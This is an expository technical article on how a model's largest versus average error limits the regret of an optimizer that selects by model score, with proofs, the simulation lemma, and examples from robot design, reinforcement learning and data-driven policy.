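# Uniform versus average-case model error and what an optimizer can gain from it

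## Models, optimizers and two ways to measure error

People make many decisions by scoring each option and choosing the one with the highest score. Engineers choose designs this way with a physics simulator, firms choose discounts, and resettlement agencies choose cities for refugee families. The scores come from a model, which may be a simulator or a formula fitted to past data, and nearly every model is wrong about some options. How much these errors harm the decision depends on which options they affect. The two usual ways to summarize a model's errors, the largest error and the average error, can rank the same two models in opposite order.

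Suppose an engineer needs a small machine that can get past an obstacle. She runs hundreds of candidate designs in a simulator, builds the one with the highest score, and measures it on a real course. Sometimes the machine does roughly what the simulator predicted, but sometimes it fails and she finds that its high score came from an error in the simulator.

Both cases occur in recent robotics. In *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026), Arza, Girardi and colleagues used a search program to test 800 designs for a drone whose side arms fold when they touch the edges of a gap. The program scored each design by the share of 100 simulated flights that got through gaps of 15 to 25 cm and recovered. The best of the first 50 designs, which the program spread evenly over the possibilities, succeeded in 15% of its flights, and the final winner in 79%.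 The team then built the winner, which folds from 31.3 cm to 14.1 cm. It flew through a 15 cm opening at about 2 metres per second and succeeded in all 20 consecutive head-on flights through a 20 cm gap. The simulator was still wrong in several respects. The real drone weighed 20% more than the simulated one, and the simulation underestimated its typical peak tilt after a crossing by 42%.

Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *RoboBuilder*, report the other case. AI coding agents designed small robots out of brick-style parts, and the team at MIT first set up the simulator from public data about those parts. The team built all fifteen designs that passed in the simulator and ran them 44 times on the real courses, but none got across. Tyres gripped less than the simulator assumed, long frames sagged, and gears lifted out of mesh. Another cause was the friction pin that joins two parts, which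 held 4.5 newton-millimetres in a bench test but 24.5 in the simulator. After an agent refitted the simulator to bench measurements and films of real runs, 66% of the new designs that passed in it also crossed the real course.

An optimizer can exploit a flaw in a simulator without detecting it. It keeps whatever scores highest, and a design is more likely to score highest if the simulator overrates it. The robot-building agents searched for a design that passed rather than the best one, but selection still favored overrated designs. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) make this point for robot control in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They write that any optimization method will use the imperfections of a physics simulator to reach a "virtual" improvement, one that exists only in the simulation.

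### The true objective, the model and the error

Some notation makes this exact. Write x for an option, such as one design. The *true objective* f(x) is the value that the option really has, for instance the measured performance of the built machine. The *model* f̂ (read "f-hat") is whatever computes the score that the engineer maximizes in place of f. It can be a simulator, a predictor fitted to data, or a reward model, which is a predictor trained on people's judgments that scores the behaviour of an AI system. The *error* is the difference between the two:

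e(x) = f̂(x) − f(x)

A positive error means that the score is too high, a negative one that it is too low.

Error in this sense concerns only the score. The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the "reality gap", the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the "performance gap", the difference between how well the same controller does in the two. The performance gap is the absolute value of the error as defined here. The drone's simulator was badly wrong about tilt, but the score was the share of flights that succeeded, so this matters only as far as it changed that share. No simulator can copy real physics exactly, and according to the review none needs to, provided the controller is robust to the differences.

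### Regret and disappointment

Let b be the best option, the one with the highest true value, and let c be the option that the engineer chooses because it has the highest score. Two quantities describe how the choice went:

regret = f(b) − f(c)

disappointment = f̂(c) − f(c)

Suppose the simulator predicts 97 for the winning design, the built machine measures 88, and the best design on the list would have measured 90. The disappointment is 9 (97 − 88) and the regret is 2 (90 − 88). The engineer chose nearly the best design even though her forecast was well off.

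Disappointment is e(c), the error at the chosen option, and she can measure it as soon as she has built that option. Regret also depends on a second option, which she usually doesn't build, in which case she can only estimate the regret.

Disappointment can be large when regret is zero, and vice versa. If a simulator adds 30 points to every design's score, the ranking doesn't change, so disappointment is 30 and regret is zero. If a simulator correctly gives 70 to a design worth 70 but gives 65 to the best design, which is worth 90, the optimizer picks the first design, with zero disappointment and a regret of 20. Because that design performs as predicted, the engineer would have no reason to suspect that a better one was missed. *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) treats ranking as a separate requirement from accurate absolute performance, in that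 methods that rank highly in simulation should also rank highly on hardware.

Statisticians meet the same pair of quantities when they pick the best treatment from a randomized experiment. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two by an identity which, in the notation above, reads

disappointment − regret = f̂(c) − f(b)

The right-hand side is the amount by which the highest score exceeds the best value available. With the numbers above, 9 − 2 = 97 − 90. Muratore and colleagues call the expected excess the "simulation optimization bias", and they call regret the "optimality gap". The identity also explains why correcting one quantity may not change the other. Regret depends only on which option the engineer picks. Subtracting the same allowance from every score improves her forecast but doesn't change her choice, so her regret stays the same.

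Decision analysts call the tendency towards disappointment the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006), *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. Their illustration contained a simulation error, and the corrected figures, in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, show regret and disappointment moving in opposite directions. The table has three options, whose estimates have a typical error of one unit. When all three options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85 and the regret is zero, since no choice is worse than another. When the true values lie one unit apart, the expected disappointment drops to 0.54, but the chooser finds the best option only 73% of the time. Each miss loses at least one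 unit, so the expected regret rises to at least 0.27.

This kind of selection also seems to account for much of the disappointment in real projects, although the records are hard to work with because they lack outcomes for the alternatives that nobody built. In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) fitted a statistical model to 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure. They attributed only about 24% of the $2.77 billion total cost overrun to estimates that were too optimistic across the board, and the rest to picking the alternative with the most favourable estimate.

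### Uniform error and average error

A model's error varies from option to option, so describing its overall accuracy requires summarizing those errors in one number. The *uniform error* ε is the largest absolute error, |e(x)|, over every option the optimizer could choose. The *average error* δ is the mean absolute error over options drawn from a stated *reference distribution*, usually the distribution of the data used to fit the model.

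A bound of ε on the uniform error limits regret to 2ε, but such a bound is hard to establish. The robot builders at MIT put the number of possible assemblies of only 25 pieces from their stock at about 10⁶⁸, and their passing robots had a median of 114 pieces. They built 135 robots, in an estimated 240 hours. Physical tests cannot locate the largest error in a space that size, so a claim about uniform error has to rest on theory or on restricting the optimizer to a much smaller set of designs. Uniform error is defined over the set the optimizer can choose from, so removing the designs with the largest errors lowers ε without changing the model.

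Average error is far easier to estimate than uniform error, because a sample is enough. But the estimate applies only to the distribution the sample came from. "The average error is 3 points" is incomplete unless we know which options were averaged, and people often leave that out.

The refitted simulator of Nehme and colleagues predicted the right outcome for 35 of 38 labelled real runs, or 92%, but the team had used many of those runs to fit it. When agents later searched in the same simulator until they found a design that passed, 66% of the passing designs also passed on the real course. The two percentages do not measure quite the same thing, since the first also counts correctly predicted failures. Still, 92% would have been far too high an estimate of the chance that the next design to pass in the simulator would also pass on the real course.

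Models fitted to data behave in the same way. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, point out that a model's error can be small and stable on the historical distribution, which past decisions produced, but significant on the distribution that a new policy produces. To show the size of the effect, they built an artificial version of the refugee-matching problem in which no way of assigning people to cities could beat random assignment. They then followed the common practice of fitting a model, optimizing the assignments against it and using a model again to estimate the benefit. The estimated employment gains were around 60%, all of them spurious. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven policies, 53 relied on such model-based estimates. *MMLA* (2026), a preprint on a learning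 architecture, gives a theorem about uniform error and regret and notes that an average validation error (the error on data held back from the fitting) "does not establish it".

Simulators go wrong because their physics omits something or uses an incorrect constant. Learned scores go wrong because, in the region where the search ends up, there was too little data or the formula was too simple. Maximizing either one is difficult for the same reason, which is that the highest-scoring options may not resemble those used to check the model.

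### Ten thousand designs and two models

Suppose the engineer has a list of 10,000 designs. Their true values lie on a scale from 0 to 100, and the best design on the list is worth 90. She has enough computing time to score the whole list with either of two models.

Model A is off by at most 2 points on every design and by 1 point on average. Model B is exact on 9,990 of the 10,000 designs, but it gives each of the other ten a score of 100 when the true value is 40. Those ten errors of 60 points give Model B an average error of 0.06 points per design.

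| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute error on any design (ε) | 2 | 60 |
| Average absolute error, all 10,000 designs counting equally (δ) | 1 | 0.06 |

Model B's average error is less than one-sixteenth of model A's, but its uniform error is thirty times as large. The reference distribution here gives every design on the list the same weight. With other weights, model B's average error can be anywhere from 0, if the ten bad designs have no weight, to 60, if they have all of it. Model A's average error is at most 2 under any weighting, because no single error exceeds 2.

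An ordinary test would also favour model B. If the engineer picked 200 designs at random, built them and compared the measurements with the scores, she would miss all ten bad designs about four times in five, and model B would then appear to have no error. The same test would show an average error of about a point for model A.

She will score all 10,000 designs and build the one with the highest score. Her result is that design's true value. Which of the two models should she use?

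## Why an error bounded everywhere costs at most twice the bound

Model A is the safer choice, even though an ordinary test would favour model B. A limit on a model's largest error also limits how much the engineer can lose by using the model to choose. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and requires no assumptions about how the model works or how the search runs.

### The regret identity

By the definition of the error, f(x) = f̂(x) − e(x). Putting this into the definition of regret, with b the best option and c the chosen one, gives

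regret = f(b) − f(c) = [f̂(b) − e(b)] − [f̂(c) − e(c)]

and, after rearranging,

regret = e(c) − e(b) − [f̂(c) − f̂(b)]

The last bracket is the model's *margin*, the number of points by which it scores the chosen option above the best one. Regret therefore equals the error at the chosen option, minus the error at the best option, minus the margin. In the earlier example, the simulator gave 97 to a design that measured 88, an error of 9. Suppose it gave 96 to the best design, which was worth 90, an error of 6. The margin is then 1, and the regret is 9 − 6 − 1 = 2, as before.

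Now suppose that no error on the list is larger than ε in either direction. The error at the chosen option is then at most ε, and the error at the best option is no lower than −ε. The margin cannot be negative, because the engineer chose the highest score. Hence

regret ≤ 2ε

Most real searches stop before they find the highest score, because the budget runs out or the search settles on a merely good region. If the chosen option scores within s points of the model's maximum, the margin can fall as low as −s, and the bound becomes

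regret ≤ 2ε + s

The bound includes the shortfall s once and the model error ε twice, since the model can be wrong about both options. This affects how the engineer should spend her time, because with model A, where ε is 2, a search that stops one point short has a bound of 5, and unlimited computing time would only lower it to 4.

The bound of 2ε cannot be lowered to a smaller multiple of ε. If two options have true values just under 2ε and 0, the model can score them just under ε and exactly ε. Both errors are within ε, but the optimizer picks the worthless option, and the regret is just under 2ε. With ε = 2, for example, a design worth 3.99 could score 1.99 and a design worth nothing could score 2, so the optimizer would pick the second. A regret this close to the bound requires errors of about ε on both options, in opposite directions, so the typical regret is often well below 2ε. But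 someone who knows only ε cannot rule out a regret this large.

For model A, the regret is at most 4. The best design on the list is worth 90, so the engineer gets a design worth at least 86. The bound does not depend on the number of designs. If she scored ten million designs instead of 10,000, she would still get a design within 4 points of the best, provided that the model was within 2 points on all ten million.

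### Sharper versions of the bound

The identity also shows which errors affect the regret. Only the difference between two errors enters it, so an error that is the same for every option cancels. A simulator that overrates every design by between 28 and 32 points has a uniform error of 32 and a nominal bound of 64, yet the regret cannot exceed 4, the difference between its largest and smallest errors. A model that gives every design half its true value is off by 45 points on a design worth 90, but it ranks the designs correctly, so the regret is zero.

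Overrating an option does harm only if the engineer chooses it, and underrating an option does harm only if it is the best one. A model that gives zero to 500 mediocre designs worth 40 each has a uniform error of at least 40, but if it is accurate on the rest of the list, the engineer loses nothing. Regret is therefore at most the largest amount by which the model overrates any option plus the amount by which it underrates the best one, and neither amount can exceed the uniform error.

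Disappointment is the error at the chosen option, so it is at most ε, half the limit on regret. If the winner scores 91 in model A, the built machine will measure between 89 and 93. Measuring it also lets the engineer tighten the limit on her regret. No design on the list is worth more than 93, because none scored above 91 and none is underrated by more than 2. If the machine measures 89.5, her regret is therefore at most 3.5. In general, regret is at most the disappointment plus ε.

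If the winner's score is more than 2ε above the runner-up's, errors within ε could not have reversed their order, so the winner really is the best option. More generally, the true difference between any two options is at least the difference in their scores minus 2ε. In the quadrotor study by Arza and colleagues, the winning drone's simulated success rate was 64 points higher than that of the best of the first 50 designs. If the simulated rates were off by less than 32 points each, the winning drone was also better in reality.

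### The same bound for reward functions

Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimize it, seems to conflict with this result. *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, a post by eric_langlois on the AI Alignment Forum (11 July 2018), addresses this conflict by arguing that, for a suitable definition of "slightly wrong", optimizing a slightly wrong reward function gives a result that is only slightly worse, not arbitrarily bad.

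The options in the post are *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in every state of some environment. A policy's return is the average reward it collects per step. The post compares the best policy under the true reward with the policy that someone found by using an approximate reward, and it sets three conditions:

- The approximate reward does not underrate the return of the best policy by more than ε.
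- Judged by the approximate reward, the chosen policy does at most ε worse than the best one.
- The approximate reward does not overrate the return of the chosen policy by more than ε.

The three inequalities bound the error at the best option, the margin and the error at the chosen option, which are the terms of the identity above. Adding them gives a regret of at most 3ε. If the approximate reward is within ε of the true one for every state and action, and the search finds the maximum of the approximate reward, the margin is at most zero and the regret is at most 2ε.

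The post then weakens the requirement that the approximate reward be accurate everywhere. It is enough that the estimate is not much too low in states the best policy often visits, and not much too high in states the chosen policy often visits. Underestimates elsewhere do no harm, so the post recommends low estimates where information is missing. According to the post, the condition on the chosen policy should be easier to meet, because that policy is available while the best one may be unknown. Meeting it still takes care, since the search steers the chosen policy towards states with high estimated rewards.

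The comparison policy also need not be the best one. If it is a human expert's policy, then by the same inequalities the chosen policy does at most 3ε worse than the expert, and may do much better. This is useful in practice because people can inspect and label what an expert does.

An example in the post shows why the definition of "slightly wrong" matters. The states are the points on a line, and the true reward is 1 at the point 1 and zero everywhere else. One approximate reward is 1 at the point 0.999 and zero elsewhere. It looks almost right, but a policy that maximizes it goes to 0.999 and earns nothing. In the terms used here, the error is −1 at the point 1 and +1 at the point 0.999, so ε is 1, the entire range of the reward, and the bound of 2 excludes nothing. The other approximate reward is 0.999 at the point 1, 0.001 at the point 0.999 and −10 at the point 2. Its largest error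 is 10, ten times that of the first. But it overrates no point by more than 0.001 and underrates the best one by only 0.001, so the regret is at most 0.002, and in fact it is zero. The post concludes that the harm comes from giving the wrong things a high value, not from getting the value of the right things somewhat wrong.

### The learning-theory version

The same inequality appeared much earlier in statistics, with predictors as the options. Suppose a team wants to choose, from a list of candidates, the predictor that will make the fewest mistakes on new cases. It cannot observe the *true risk*, the expected rate of mistakes on new cases, so it picks the candidate with the lowest *sample risk*, the rate of mistakes on a sample. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimization. The sample risk corresponds to the model and the true risk to the true objective, with the sign reversed because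 lower risk is better. The regret, which learning theory calls the excess risk, is at most twice the largest gap between sample risk and true risk over all the candidates.

Learning theory provides a way to establish ε. A single predictor's sample error rate is an average over independent cases from the same population, so it is rarely far from its expected value. With N predictors fixed in advance and n cases, all N sample error rates are within √(ln(2N/d)/(2n)) of their expected values at once, with probability at least 1 − d. For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this gives an ε of 0.023, so the chosen predictor's error rate is at most 4.6 percentage points higher than the best candidate's. With a million predictors, ε rises only to 0.030. An engineer has no such formula for a simulator with the wrong friction coefficient, because running it more times does not average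 out the error.

The analogy is close, though, for the part of a learned simulator's error that comes from limited data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, treat the policies a planner might choose as the list of predictors, and the observations used to estimate the simulator as the sample. Choosing the best policy in the estimated simulator then corresponds to empirical risk minimization. *Approximate Planning*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning (training policies by reward), splits the error of a learned policy into an estimation error, which comes from the data, and an optimization error, which comes from imperfect planning and corresponds to the term s.

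### Where the bound is uninformative

The regret of any choice from a list is at most the gap between the list's best and worst options, so a bound of 2ε is useful only when ε is less than half that gap. A model that scores every design at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 is never wrong by more than 50 points. Its regret bound is therefore 100, and choosing with it is the same as choosing at random. Model B's largest error is 60, so its bound is 120, which is more than the largest possible regret on that scale.

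Pass-or-fail scores make this worse. Nehme and colleagues' robots either crossed the course or did not, so their simulator was either right about a design or off by the full range of the score. One wrong prediction on any possible design therefore raises ε to the full range.

Something similar happens when the error lies in a constraint. Suppose an engineer wants the lightest bracket that can hold 100 newtons, and each gram of bracket adds 2 newtons of strength, so the right answer is 50 grams. Her simulator weighs brackets perfectly but overstates their strength by 2 newtons. A 49-gram bracket passes with a simulated strength of 100 newtons, but its real strength is 98, so it breaks. The simulator was off by only 2% on strength, but it was wrong about the design's entire value, because a broken bracket is worth nothing. Optimization makes this problem common, because the lightest acceptable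 design usually sits right at the limit, where any overestimate of strength makes it fail.

If she knows that no simulated strength is off by more than 2 newtons, she can protect herself by requiring 102 in the simulator. Every bracket that passes will then really hold at least 100. She may reject some good brackets, but never one that really holds 104 or more, so her choice weighs no more than the lightest bracket of that strength, which is 52 grams. In this example the protection adds at most 2 grams. It adds more where a little extra strength takes a lot more weight, and if no design on the list has that much strength to spare, she may find none that passes.

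### Simulations that run over many steps

So far each option has had a single score and a single error. Many simulators instead compute a score by stepping forward through time, and their builders measure accuracy one step at a time. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* considers only errors in the reward. One objection to the post was that uniform bounds are unrealistic in many cases. A commenter pointed out that it assumes a known and correct model of the system. If the simulator also mispredicts what happens next, one-step errors accumulate, and a classic result called the *simulation lemma* limits by how much.

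The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. At each step the policy earns a reward between 0 and 1. Its value is the expected sum of these rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by gᵗ, where the discount g is just below 1. The value is at most 1/(1−g), which is 100 when g is 0.99. The discount can also be treated as a probability of 1−g that the run ends at each step, so a run with g = 0.99 lasts about 100 steps on average.

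Two numbers describe the simulator's one-step accuracy. The reward error eR is the largest error in the expected reward over all states and actions. The transition error eP is the largest sum of absolute errors in the next-state probabilities over all states and actions. If the simulator sends a machine to the wrong state 0.5% of the time, one probability is 0.005 too high and another is 0.005 too low, so eP is 0.01.

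Take one fixed policy, and let V(s) be its true value from state s and V̂(s) its value in the simulator. Either value is the reward now plus g times the expected value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other splits the gap at s into parts with three causes:

- The simulator gets the current reward wrong, which contributes at most eR.
- The simulator gets the probabilities of the next state wrong. The values of the next states lie between 0 and 1/(1−g), and the errors in the probabilities add up to zero, so it makes no difference if we measure those values from the middle of their range. None is then further than 1/(2(1−g)) from zero, and this part contributes at most g·eP/(2(1−g)).
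- The simulator's value for the next state is itself wrong. If D is the largest gap at any state, this contributes at most g·D.

Since this holds at every state, it holds where the gap is largest, so D ≤ eR + g·eP/(2(1−g)) + g·D. Moving g·D to the left and dividing by 1−g gives the lemma:

D ≤ eR/(1−g) + g·eP/(2(1−g)²)

Lobel and Parr (2024) state the classic result in this form in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The result goes back to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's work on exploration. The lemma holds for every policy, so D is a uniform error over policies. An optimizer that picks the best policy in the simulator can therefore lose at most 2D, by the same argument as before.

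With g = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 contributes 1 to D, so optimization loses at most 2 points out of 100. A transition error of 0.01 contributes 49.5, so the bound on the loss is 99. The difference comes from the square in the denominator. A reward error reduces the total a little at each of about 100 steps, while a transition error can put the run in a bad state at any of those steps and each time lose all the reward from then on. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast and calls the reward error not severe compared with the transition error. The transition term also scales with the maximum reward, which is 1 here, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version that includes this factor.

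A loss of 99 out of 100 is an overestimate, however. The derivation lets the simulator misplace the same amount of probability afresh at each step, including the probability that it has already misplaced. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the true and simulated distributions still overlaps after t steps, which is at least (1 − eP/2)ᵗ. Their bound on the gap for one policy is

D ≤ 1/(1−g) − (1−eR)/(1 − g(1 − eP/2))

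and they prove that no smaller one is possible. With g = 0.99 and a transition error of 0.01 it gives 33.1 instead of 49.5, and so at most 66.2 after optimization. For small errors the two bounds nearly agree. At a transition error of 0.001 the classic lemma gives 4.95 and the sharper bound 4.72, so the steep growth is real. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) infers from this result that better guarantees must come from changing how people train simulators, because a sharper analysis of the gap has little left to offer.

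An example adapted from Lobel and Parr's proof that their bound is tight shows how much an optimizer can lose. A robot earns 1 point per step until it gets stuck, and nothing afterwards. An engineer must choose between a careful gait and a fast one. The careful gait never gets stuck in reality, but it gets stuck on 0.5% of steps in the simulator. The fast gait gets stuck on 1% of steps in reality, but on slightly less than 0.5% in the simulator. The transition error is 0.01 for both. In the simulator both gaits are worth about 67 points, with the fast one slightly ahead, so the engineer picks the fast one. In reality the careful gait is worth 100 points and the fast one about 50. She loses half of the achievable value because the simulator's chance of getting stuck was off by about half a percentage point per step for each gait.

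Not every transition error produces a gap this large. Jamieson's lecture slides for a course on statistical reinforcement learning give an exact form of the lemma, which expresses the gap as a sum of one-step errors along the simulated run, each weighted by the true values of the states whose probabilities the simulator gets wrong. An error contributes nothing if it occurs in a state that the policy never reaches in the simulation, or if it only shifts probability between states from which the policy would earn the same.

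### Why one-step accuracy is not enough

The ε in the bound of 2ε is the largest error in the total score over the whole run. In the two-gait example, the simulator's one-step error was one percentage point, summed over the next states, but its error in the careful gait's total score was 33 points. Someone who used the one-step error as ε would expect to lose at most 0.02 points.

A small reproduction study suggests that one-step accuracy can even rank simulators wrongly. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel, a neural network that learns to predict how an action will change a scene. A planner uses its predictions to steer a point through a door between two rooms. Singh compared three trained versions, including the one its developers released, whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. When the goal was 25 frames ahead, the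 versions with smaller one-step errors reached it more often. When the goal was 100 frames ahead, success rates ranged from 14% to 80%, and the least accurate version produced by far the best plans. The two most accurate versions ended up farther from the goal than a policy that moved at random. The study covers one simple task and three networks, each trained once, so the reversed order may well be an accident of those three, but it does show that a lower one-step error does not guarantee better plans.

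One remedy, described in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to learn a model that predicts a complete sequence of states from a sequence of actions, so that errors do not pass from one simulated step to the next. The more common remedy is to keep the simulated runs short.

For undiscounted runs of exactly H steps, Lobel and Parr give the classic bound on the gap for one policy as eR·H + eP·H(H−1)/4. This allows a loss of up to twice that amount after optimization, which the table shows for a transition error of 0.01 and no reward error.

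| Steps in the run | Largest possible total | Largest loss allowed | Loss as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 12.25 | 24.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 49.5% |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 99.5% |

A simulator that is nearly useless for planning 200 steps ahead may thus be adequate for planning ten. Engineers usually care about the long run, however, so many controllers plan only a few steps, take the first action, observe the real state and plan again. Each plan then starts without the errors of the last. *HaM-World* (2026), which describes a learned simulator of this kind, plans 6 steps ahead, and the planner TD-MPC2 looks 5 steps ahead in the same experiments. When the team varied the planning length without changing the trained simulator, longer planning was not always better, because it covered more of the future but also accumulated more error.

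Planning with a smaller discount than the real one has a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues show that the discount controls how many policies could be optimal. In a problem with ten states and two actions, a discount of zero typically leaves one candidate, the policy that always takes the largest immediate reward, while a discount close to 1 leaves at least 256 of the 1,024 policies. With fewer candidates, the search has fewer chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the data. In experiments on 1,000 random problems of this size with a true discount of 0.99, the best planning discount was often lower than the true one and tended to rise with more data.

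In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) separate the loss into a part due to short-sighted planning and a part due to the imperfect simulator. They find that both parts shrink when actions have little influence on the next state, or when all states are about equally valuable. Short planning loses the most when an early sacrifice is rewarded much later, because a planner that stops before the reward will never choose the sacrifice, however good its simulator.

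A third approach starts many short simulated runs from states that the real system has already visited. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives bounds for these branched runs and for runs simulated from beginning to end. With g = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the bound for full runs multiplies the simulator's one-step error by 19,800, while the bound for branched runs multiplies it by only 200 for each simulated step. Both bounds also contain a large penalty for any difference between the new policy and the one that produced the data. The first version of the branched bound is lowest when the simulator isn't used at all. But the simulator's measured error grew more slowly as the policy changed than that version assumes, and more slowly still with enough data. A revised bound that uses such measurements is lower for short runs than for none, provided that the error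 is low enough.

Their experiments are consistent with this. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the best schedule gradually lengthened the runs from 1 step to 15, and single-step runs gave much of the benefit. Runs of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained worse policies than shorter ones, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. Their bounds use the average error over the states a policy visits, which a team can estimate from data, whereas the simulation lemma needs the largest error over all states and actions.

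## Why a small average error gives no such guarantee

In general, a small average error doesn't limit the engineer's regret. However small it is, the highest-scoring option can still be one of the worst. This matters because an average error is much easier to establish than a largest error.

### A construction that works for any average error

Suppose that true values and scores both run from 0 to B, and let δ be any positive number below B, however small. A fraction δ/B of the options have a true value of 0 and a score of B, and the rest have a true value just below B and are scored exactly. The average error is then (δ/B) × B = δ. The worthless options have the highest scores, so the optimizer picks one of them, and the regret is about B. A smaller δ makes the worthless options rarer, but an optimizer that scores every option still picks one as long as any remain.

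Model B is built the same way. The engineer who uses it builds one of the ten designs that score 100 but are worth 40, so her disappointment is 60. The best design is worth 90, so her regret is 50. With model A, whose average error is about 17 times larger, her regret could not exceed 4.

When the list of options is finite, the average error does set some limit on regret. If N options have an average absolute error of δ, their absolute errors add up to Nδ. Regret is at most the sum of the absolute errors for the chosen option and the best option, so it is at most Nδ. For model B this limit is 600 points on a 100-point scale. To guarantee a regret of at most 4 on a list of 10,000 designs, the average error would have to be at most 0.0004. If the options vary continuously, as lengths and angles do, the average error sets no limit on regret.

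Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove similar results for commonly reported accuracy measures. One is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model's predictions account for, where 1 means perfect prediction. R² can be arbitrarily close to 1 when the model's highest-scoring option is the worst on the list, and far below zero when the model picks the best option. Two models can also have the same mean squared error even though one has zero regret and the other has the largest regret possible. Regret stays within a given amount on every list if and only if the model never ranks the worse of two options first when their true values differ by more than that amount.

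Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They fitted 432 models to design problems for which they had computed every true value, such as choosing among 15,625 neural-network architectures. In the least favourable conditions, the rank correlation between a model's R² and the regret from using it was only 0.33.

### What an average error does promise

An average error does limit how common large errors are. By *Markov's inequality*, at most a fraction δ/t of the options can have an absolute error of t or more. If a larger fraction had such errors, those options alone would push the average above δ. For model B and errors of 60 points, the limit is 0.06/60, or 0.1% of the list, which is exactly the share that its ten bad designs make up.

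The inequality applies to an option drawn from the reference distribution without regard to its score. If the engineer draws a design at random, the probability that model B's score is off by 10 points or more is at most 0.6%. For model A, the inequality gives an upper bound of 10%, although the true probability is zero. Model B would be a good choice for someone who only needed forecasts for randomly drawn designs. But the optimizer selects designs by their scores, and model B's scores are wrong for all ten designs that it scores at 100.

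Ma and Zhao show that when an optimizer compares N randomly drawn options, its winner can be up to about N times as likely as a random option to be badly overrated. A test on random options can therefore understate the risk by up to about that factor. Ma and Zhao propose testing winners instead. The engineer repeatedly draws a pool of designs and builds the one the model picks. If 59 winners in a row perform as predicted, she can be 95% confident that fewer than one winner in twenty is badly overrated. Random testing needs roughly N times as many measurements for the same assurance.

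This test limits only the disappointment. A winner that performs as predicted may still be far worse than the best design in its pool. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, any test that also certifies the regret needs a number of measurements proportional to N. The test result also applies only to the model and pools she tested.

Random tests are a poor guide to the largest error for a related reason. Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*, trained 120 neural networks that run partly on an optical processor. Such a processor never matches its design exactly, so the team described each device by 32 properties, such as the tilt of a lens, that can vary within tolerances. They tested every network on 1,000 random devices and then searched for the device with the largest error. For every network, the search found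 an error 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest among the random devices. For four of the networks, they also tested 100,000 random devices, and the largest error was only 47% to 68% of the one the search found.

The team simulated all the hardware and chose representative tolerances, so the exact factors may not carry over to real devices. The search also gives only a lower bound on the largest error, since a better search might find a worse device.

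### Options that the data leave out

In all these examples the reference distribution gave every option some weight. If an option has no weight, the model's error on it doesn't affect the average. Suppose the engineer fitted her model to the 9,000 designs on her list that have short frames, and it is exact on all of them, so its average error over those designs is zero. The model may still give any score to the 1,000 designs with long frames, and the optimizer will pick one of them if it scores higher than every short-frame design. Testing more short frames would not reveal the problem.

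Optimizers often end up far from a model's training data. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for wing designs, notes that the errors of its fitted model vary most far from the data, which is where optimization pushes the search. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) compared well-operating plans from a fitted model with plans from a physics simulator. The differences were larger in three cases, mainly where the plans lay near or beyond the edge of the training data, but even those plans stayed near the best region, which limited the harm.

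A reference distribution that gives every option some weight doesn't solve the problem, because the model is trained on only a finite sample from it. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) makes this point about inputs that consist of yes-or-no features. With 100 features there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so any practical sample leaves out nearly all of them.

A curve fitted to data can also have a small average error but large errors between the data points. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a neural network on 1,000 points of a wavy curve. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its largest was 0.19, about 68 times as large.

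They also prove that no training method can avoid this in general. Suppose we know only that some neural network of a given size computes the true function. Such a network can compute a function that is zero everywhere except for a narrow bump. Wherever the learner places its m sample points, a narrow enough bump can miss them all. The data are then the same whether the true function has the bump or is zero everywhere, so whatever the learner returns is wrong by at least half the bump's height in one of the two cases. Choosing each sample point based on the earlier ones doesn't help.

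The number of samples needed to rule out such bumps grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In one of their examples, with 15 inputs and a seven-layer network, guaranteeing an error of 1/1024 takes more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The number needed for a small average error grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021), an earlier paper by Grohs and Voigtlaender, shows that with d inputs, the number of samples needed for a guaranteed error of ε grows at least in proportion to ε⁻ᵈ. With ten inputs, halving the guaranteed error multiplies this minimum by about a thousand.

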